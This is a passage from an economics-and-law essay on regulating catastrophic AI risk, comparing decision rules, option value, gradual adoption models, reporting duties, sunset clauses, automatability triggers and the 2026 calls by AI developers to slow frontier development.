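| **A hundredth** | 99 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0099 |
| **A thousandth** | 999 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |
| **All smaller amounts** | No limit | Falls 100-fold each step | About 0.00001 | Falls tenfold each step | No limit |

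With the thin tail, the worse outcomes soon add very little, and the total is about 0.01. With the fat tail, each row adds another 0.01 forever, so the expected harm is infinite. A society that accepted this result would pay almost anything to reduce the danger.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that the theorem needs special conditions. In his simplified version, the expected harm is finite as long as

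$$\gamma < k + 2$$

where *k* is larger when the tail is thinner. A fat tail alone is not enough. With γ at 2.5 and *k* at 1.5 the harm is finite, and with γ at 3.5 and *k* at 1 it is infinite. Weitzman usually worked with the value of an extra dollar of consumption, for which the condition is the stricter γ < *k* + 1. Nordhaus claims that his first example passes this test too, but 2.5 is not less than 2.5, so it just fails.

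He has a better argument against the first ingredient. If ruin is infinitely bad, a society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even when the chance of a collision is one in 10 to the power of a million. No society behaves like that, so he suggests treating ruin as extremely but finitely bad, much as the value of a statistical life treats a single death.

Nordhaus also points out that the theorem doesn't include policy. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, their danger should have no bearing on what a government does. Likewise, the size of the most extreme AI disasters is no reason to adopt a reporting requirement that can't prevent them, however fat the tail is.

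For climate change, Nordhaus could also use evidence from the ancient climate and from past economic collapses, and he found no tail fat enough to trigger the theorem. AI has no such record. The number of people alive does limit the possible deaths, and at $10 million per life, the extinction of the American population would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. Capping the harm this way makes the total finite, but the total then depends on the cap. In the fat-tailed example, stopping where consumption has fallen to a thousandth of its original level gives a total of about 0.03, and stopping at a millionth gives twice that. An assessor who caps the harm should therefore show the result with more than one cap.

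### The argument over regulating AI

The law professor John McGinnis thinks the answer for AI is clear. In *The Folly of Regulating against AI’s Existential Threat* (2022), he finds "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks at present. His argument has five parts:

1. **Regulators can't tell which research is dangerous, so they would obstruct useful work.** This is a strong objection to banning lines of research. It has little force against a duty to report incidents, which doesn't require officials to choose between lines of research.
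2. **The risks are neither imminent nor probable.** Even if so, a small chance of an enormous harm can outweigh a modest cost. McGinnis also contrasts uncertain risks with "the certainty of substantial benefits", but the relevant benefits are the ones a rule would prevent, and those are uncertain too.
3. **National rules could help rogue nations overtake democracies.** They could if they slow development a good deal. Filing a report does not.
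4. **International rules can't work, because nobody can verify that another country isn't doing forbidden research.** This is a serious difficulty for a treaty that bans research. An agreement to share warnings could still be useful if some countries held a few back.
5. **Subsidising safe AI is better, because it builds up knowledge of the dangers.** A government can do this and require reports as well. The reports would add to the same knowledge.

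His case is therefore fairly strong against a halt but weak against the laws that American states have since passed. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes a broader argument on his side, that the future needs protection from law more than law needs protection from the future. This is a useful warning about indirect harms, but it gives no way to tell a harmful law from a useful one that imposes little burden.

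Druzin and colleagues answer McGinnis directly and conclude the opposite, that international law obliges states to regulate AI's existential risk. Their first premise is that the threat is serious enough for precaution to apply even though scientists disagree about whether it exists. The standard is low, since an international tribunal has asked only for "plausible indications of potential risks", and the surveys of researchers probably meet it.

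The second premise, that precaution is binding law outside environmental matters, is more doubtful. Treaties on chemicals and food safety use the principle, but Druzin and colleagues themselves cite a 2006 World Trade Organization panel, which found that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle of law.

They also need precaution to *require* action, not just permit it. Some rulings support this by linking precaution to a state's duty of care. Others treat precaution as a defence for a state that has chosen to regulate. In 2010 the International Court of Justice ruled that precaution did not reverse the burden of proof under a river treaty.

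Finally, they deny that costs override the duty. They correctly distinguish the cost-*effective* measures that the Rio Declaration calls for from weighing costs against benefits, but a government still has to decide how much risk to remove before it can look for the cheapest way to do it. They also rely on *Laws of Fear*, in which Sunstein accepted an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for dangers without known probabilities. His 2024 article attaches a condition about what a society gives up, so his position supports cheap rules better than costly ones.

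Even a state that accepted every premise would not know which law to pass. Sharing information about risks might satisfy a duty of care. In one passage, Druzin and colleagues go much further and call for AI products to be kept off the market until developers fully understand their potential harms. No developer could meet that standard today, so in practice it would halt the release of AI products.

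### When both choices could end in disaster

The decision rules differ most clearly when regulation could prevent one catastrophe and cause another. Suppose AI might kill a tenth of Americans, a loss of $340 trillion, and a natural pandemic might do the same. AI would help develop vaccines against the pandemic, so halting AI for two years would make the pandemic more dangerous.

The 0.7% chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years comes from the expert forecasts, and the other probabilities are invented. The halt costs about $150 billion, the cost of a two-year delay for ten developers the size of the one in the earlier example. The reporting duty costs $50 million a year and removes 1% of the AI risk.

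| Over ten years | AI catastrophe | Pandemic | Total risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No law** | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.2% | None |
| **Reporting duty** | 0.693% | 0.5% | 1.193% | $0.5 billion |
| **Two-year halt** | 0.35% | 0.7% | 1.05% | $150 billion |

Both policies have positive expected value. The duty prevents about $24 billion of expected harm at a cost of half a billion dollars. The halt lowers the total risk by 0.15 percentage points, which is worth $510 billion, or $360 billion after costs. But if the halt raised the pandemic risk to 0.9% instead of 0.7%, it would produce a net loss of $320 billion. Nobody could confidently tell a 0.7% risk from a 0.9% risk, so the expected value of the halt is of little use in deciding whether to adopt it.

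The other rules handle the case less well:

| Rule | Reporting duty | Two-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected value** | Adopt | Adopt or reject, depending on a guess |
| **Weak precaution** | Permitted | Permitted, and so is refusing it |
| **Strong precaution** | Too weak | Required because of AI, forbidden because of the pandemic |
| **Literal maximin** | Reject | Reject |
| **Sunstein's two questions** | Adopt, since little is lost | No clear answer |
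| **Limit of 0.5% on AI risk** | Too weak | Adopt |
| **Limit of 1% on total risk** | Too weak | Too weak |

Maximin sounds like the most cautious rule, but under it the best option is to do nothing, because both catastrophes remain possible under every option and the worst cases differ only in cost. The limit on AI risk gives a clear answer, but only by ignoring the pandemic. The halt would meet that limit even if the pandemic risk rose to 5%. A limit on total risk includes the pandemic, but none of the three options meets it, so it doesn't help a legislature that has to choose one.

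The dismal theorem fails here too, because if both catastrophes have infinite expected harm, comparing those harms can't show which is worse. Sunstein accepts that no simple rule will work in the hardest cases and that "some kind of judgment must be made".

### A cheap duty and a costly halt

The rules disagree much less about the reporting duty than about the halt. Under strong precaution and the fixed limits, the duty is insufficient, which is a reason to do more rather than drop it. Literal maximin rejects the duty, but only because of its half-billion-dollar cost. The same rules range from requiring the halt to forbidding it, and strong precaution does both.

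A legislator can therefore support a cheap duty without first deciding which rule is right. The duty must really be cheap, though, because indirect costs of $5 billion a year would outweigh the harm it prevents. It must also not delay the vaccines for long. If a two-year halt adds 0.2 percentage points to the pandemic risk and shorter delays add proportionally less, a delay of more than about three and a half weeks would make the duty do more harm than good. A duty to file reports is unlikely to cause such a delay.

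The duty also has to reduce AI risk. If it removed none, it would fail an expected-value test too, and its remaining support would come from decision rules that don't measure what a law achieves.

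## Regulating now or waiting to learn more

A legislature that can't determine how dangerous AI is could wait until it knows more. Economists call the value of being able to decide later, with better information, *option value*. But a disaster may happen before the legislature acts. Acting early also has a downside if the law turns out to be unnecessary and nobody repeals it.

### A two-year example

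Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new kind of AI has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is, it will cause a $100 billion disaster within two years unless a law prevents it, and there is a 30% chance that the disaster comes in the first year. The law costs $4 billion a year and works perfectly. At the end of the first year, everyone learns whether the AI is dangerous.

If the legislature acts now, it pays $4 billion for the first year and keeps the law for a second year only if the danger is real. The expected cost is $4.8 billion. If it waits, it pays nothing unless the danger is real. In that case it has a 30% chance of losing $100 billion and a 70% chance of finding out in time and paying $4 billion. In billions of dollars, the expected cost is

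$$0.2 \times (0.3 \times 100 + 0.7 \times 4) = 6.56$$

so it should act now. Small changes to the story reverse the answer.

| Situation | Act now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **As described** | $4.8 billion | $6.56 billion | Act now |
| **Society can repair most of the harm, leaving a $10 billion loss** | $4.8 billion | $1.16 billion | Wait |
| **The legislature can never repeal the law** | $8 billion | $6.56 billion | Wait |
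| **It can never repeal the law, and nobody learns anything in the first year** | $8 billion | $9.76 billion | Act now |

Waiting is also better in the original case if the chance of a first-year disaster is below about 21%. If the legislature can repeal the law, this threshold doesn't depend on whether anyone learns anything during the year, because passing the law now doesn't commit anyone to keeping it. Option value is a reason to delay a law only if the law is hard to undo. People who want to regulate early are usually thinking about disasters that can't be reversed, while their opponents are thinking about how long a bad law could last.

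### Adopting a dangerous technology slowly

MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to the technology itself in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, so "waiting" means holding back AI instead of a law. They model an economy of many industries, each of which can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the industries that switched can't go back, and they suffer damage proportional to how capable the technology has become.

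Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming. In one numerical example, that chance starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. Industries should therefore switch to the new technology gradually, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. If half the industries that switched would be unable to switch back, and the damage would be one to five times an industry's output, the last ones should switch after about 40 years.

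The surprising result is that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. When its growth rate rises from 2.6% to 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. This is because faster improvement makes a permanent disaster worse, and a short delay gives up little compared with a long and prosperous future.

This depends heavily on the discount rate of 4%. At that rate, permanent damage that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of 71 times its first-year amount, and at 3.8% growth the multiple is 500. At a discount rate of 7%, the higher of the two official American rates, the multiples would be 23 and 31. The example also assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, which makes early delay almost free.

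Private firms switch too soon because they bear only part of the damage. If the damage in an industry would be four times its output and the firm would bear half of it, the model's formula puts the best time for society to switch at about 40 years, assuming growth of 2.6%. The firm would switch after about 29. A tax could close the gap if the government knew how much damage each industry could do. A simpler remedy is to let low-risk industries choose when to switch and make the most dangerous ones wait until a set date.

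The model is a good argument for slowing down dangerous uses of AI, which a reporting duty doesn't do. The model also assumes that society learns about the danger just as quickly whether or not it uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on such assumptions, and that faster adoption can be better if regulation prevents misuse.

### What the newer models change

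Some of a technology's dangers become visible only when people use it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) proposes that a regulator first decide whether a developer may release an algorithm or must test it under restrictions. The regulator would then use the test results to decide whether to allow or withdraw the algorithm.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, consider two ways of learning about a technology: expanding its use, which can't be reversed, and waiting, which delays the benefits. They propose that a regulator cap how far a company may scale up the technology in each period, then raise or hold the cap as evidence arrives. Under this policy, even if the company knows more than the regulator and cares less about the harm, society does at least as well as if the regulator had controlled the technology directly. The regulator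 also never has a reason to abandon the policy halfway. However, the guarantee is weak if the regulator's own information is poor.

Two papers from November 2026 also consider safety research. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among serving customers, researching stronger AI models, and researching safety. What the laboratory learns about safety protects every later AI model, so learning it early is better.

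Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, starts from a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe during 18 months of rapid progress. If customers give up 11.5% of their services during that period so that the laboratory can do a constant amount of extra safety research, the risk falls to 58%. If the laboratory instead devotes more than a third of its compute to safety at the start and less later, the risk falls to 51% with the same loss of services to customers. These percentages come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present them as estimates.

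Gan tried 13 possibilities for how safety research works, and compared rules chosen with and without knowing which was true. In the ten where safety work doesn't also make models more capable, a fixed rule chosen in advance left the risk at most 0.28 percentage points higher than the best similar rule chosen with full knowledge. In those cases, a regulator would gain very little by waiting to find out. In the other three, not knowing raised the risk by up to 5 or 6 points at the same level of spending.

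All 13 possibilities assume that safety research works reasonably well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows what happens if it doesn't, using a scenario in which a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months. Safety research then has to halve the danger almost six times, which takes about 17 of the 30 months available even with all the laboratory's compute. If the research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the regulator can't keep both promises under any rule. Nobody has measured how productive the research is. A pause doesn't remove all the danger in the meantime, because people go on using the existing models.

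### Why reporting duties are different

All these rules rely on someone learning how dangerous AI is. A reporting requirement can help produce that information, which is a benefit apart from any disaster the reports directly prevent.

In the two-year example, suppose the $4 billion law is in force and can be repealed. A separate reporting duty costs $50 million and might show six months early whether the danger is real. There is an 80% chance that it isn't, in which case repealing the law six months sooner saves $2 billion. Knowing early is therefore worth $1.6 billion on average, and the duty pays for itself if it has more than about a 3% chance of settling the question early. A legislature that had chosen to wait would gain even more from knowing early, because it could pass the law before a disaster in the second half of the year.

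Few other rules have this advantage. A ban prevents people from learning through use, and a lawsuit usually produces evidence only after someone has been hurt. But reports are useful only if they could change a decision. Because the states define what must be reported narrowly, legislators could easily mistake a year with no reports for a sign of safety.

### Duties that grow

The main objection is that reporting duties usually grow. American federal agencies have a similar duty to study and disclose the effects of major projects, in an environmental impact statement they must write beforehand. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), cites a 2014 report by Congress's auditor, which found that the average statement took 1,675 days (more than four and a half years) and cost between $250,000 and $2 million.

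Legal duties on frontier AI developers have already begun to grow. Illinois added a yearly audit to California's approach less than ten months after California's governor signed SB 53, and several proposals would widen incident reporting. Some of this growth responds to evidence, since the attack on Hugging Face showed how much the existing definition of a reportable incident leaves out. Repealing duties is harder than adding them, because a legislature has to find time for it and companies that already have compliance departments may not mind a rule that burdens new rivals.

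In the two-year example, acting now costs less than waiting only if the legislature is at least 45% likely to repeal the law on learning that the danger isn't real. A legislature that doubts its successors would repeal the law can provide for that repeal in the law itself.

A *sunset clause* makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This gets rid of useless laws, but a deadlocked legislature might also let a necessary one lapse. In the example, a sunset clause is better than a permanent law if the chance of such a lapse is below about 24%, but the chance could be higher when the legislature is closely divided.

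A *scheduled review* keeps the law in force while officials report on whether it works, so the law doesn't lapse by accident. However, legislators can ignore the report. Combining reviews with expiry dates seems better for frontier AI. The basic duty to report incidents could be permanent and regularly reviewed, while costlier additions such as audits could expire unless renewed.

Thresholds need updating even if the duties stay the same. According to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, training a model with 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same training would cost $25 million by 2027. An agency could adjust the threshold faster than the legislature could amend the statute, but it could use that power to expand the law, so the legislature might limit the adjustments it can make.

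### Rules that wait until compliance is cheap

The LawAI paper instead proposes that a legislature pass a rule now that takes effect only when AI can cheaply do most of the work of complying with it, such as running safety tests, watching for incidents and writing reports. The paper calls this condition an *automatability trigger*. AI systems are likely to take over much of the work of complying with AI laws. The paper's two authors say they usually disagree about how much to regulate AI, and the idea is meant to appeal to both sides.

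Their sample bill would fine anyone who exported, without permission, the weights of a model that cost more than $10 million to train and that made it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The bill would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated tool existed that could:

- tell whether a model was covered, wrongly including no more than 1% of models and wrongly missing no more than 1%;
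- check a model for $10,000 or less, on fair terms for every company;
- produce a summary that a person could review.

The saving on each test could be large. The Future Society estimated that an outside evaluation of one of the largest models would cost €410,000, about 40 times the price in the sample bill. The trigger would also protect small companies by capping the cost for everyone, and it would show software firms that a market for such tools was coming. But it can't reduce the cost of guarding a data centre or of a waiting period fixed by law.

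Making the existing state laws wait for the trigger would probably be a mistake. They directly cost roughly $17 million a year, of which about $10 million pays for New York's office, so automation could save the companies at most about $7 million a year. Based on the expert forecast of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, a law that removes 1% of the risk prevents about $2.4 billion of expected harm to Americans each year. Even if AI disasters never did more than $100 billion of damage, the law would prevent about $39 million of expected harm a year. The trigger makes more sense for a rule that covers thousands of small firms and addresses moderate harms.

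The greater danger, which the LawAI paper acknowledges, is that the law is triggered only after the harm has occurred. AI that can help someone build a pathogen may arrive before AI that can reliably detect this ability. The accuracy requirement in the sample bill could also delay the law for years. To be 95% confident that a tool misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, officials would have to test it on about 300 models they already knew to be dangerous, and the tool would have to catch every one. Far fewer such models exist. A Commerce Secretary who disliked the law could also decline to find that a suitable tool existed.

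A backstop date would remove most of this risk. The law could take effect when the tool is ready or after, say, 18 months, whichever comes first. Companies would still have a reason to develop the tool, and the public would know the longest it might have to wait.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

During 2026, many people inside the AI companies came to believe that waiting was the riskier choice. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within about a week in *How to pace the US frontier*, offering what they called tentative proposals for American rules. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged companies to slow down because capabilities were advancing faster than safeguards.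 Other major developers backed him, but policymakers' reactions were mixed (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*).

Amodei's second essay, on November 30, included the legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help build its successor. An agency could extend the period, so it roughly resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's adjustable speed limit. Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model. The company had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, which would make up some of the lost time. Hours after the essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass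 human intelligence.

Critics suspected self-interest. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argued that Amodei had no plan for keeping regulators in check. Le Pogam also argued, like Sacks, that costly rules favour rich laboratories. Anthropic had also raised $81.3 billion on the stock market less than two weeks earlier. But a company loses sales when it delays its own product, so a delay is stronger evidence of real concern than an essay is.

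The same article shows the limits of slowing down voluntarily. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and it had no obligation to match Anthropic's delay. At the end of November, federal policy still relied on voluntary measures. Amodei considered these inadequate because only a law could ensure that every company complied.

That may change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to widen incident reporting, require disclosure and audits for AI that helps build new AI, and override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. More than two dozen House members from both parties had also joined a new AI safety caucus. None of the proposed changes had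 become law, and President Trump could veto a bill he disliked.

One reason to hesitate over limiting the speed of AI development is that the United States might permanently lose its lead to China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. If American companies slowed down, their Chinese rivals would have less to copy, so the United States would lose less of its lead than many people assume. Limits on compute or research would still reduce that lead.

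Legislatures are also slow to act after they decide to regulate. Illinois's governor signed its law in July 2026, but the audits don't begin until January 2028, almost 18 months later. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at nearly everything. If progress is anywhere near that fast and a legislature waits for clear evidence before drafting a similar law, the period it wanted to regulate could be over before the law takes effect.
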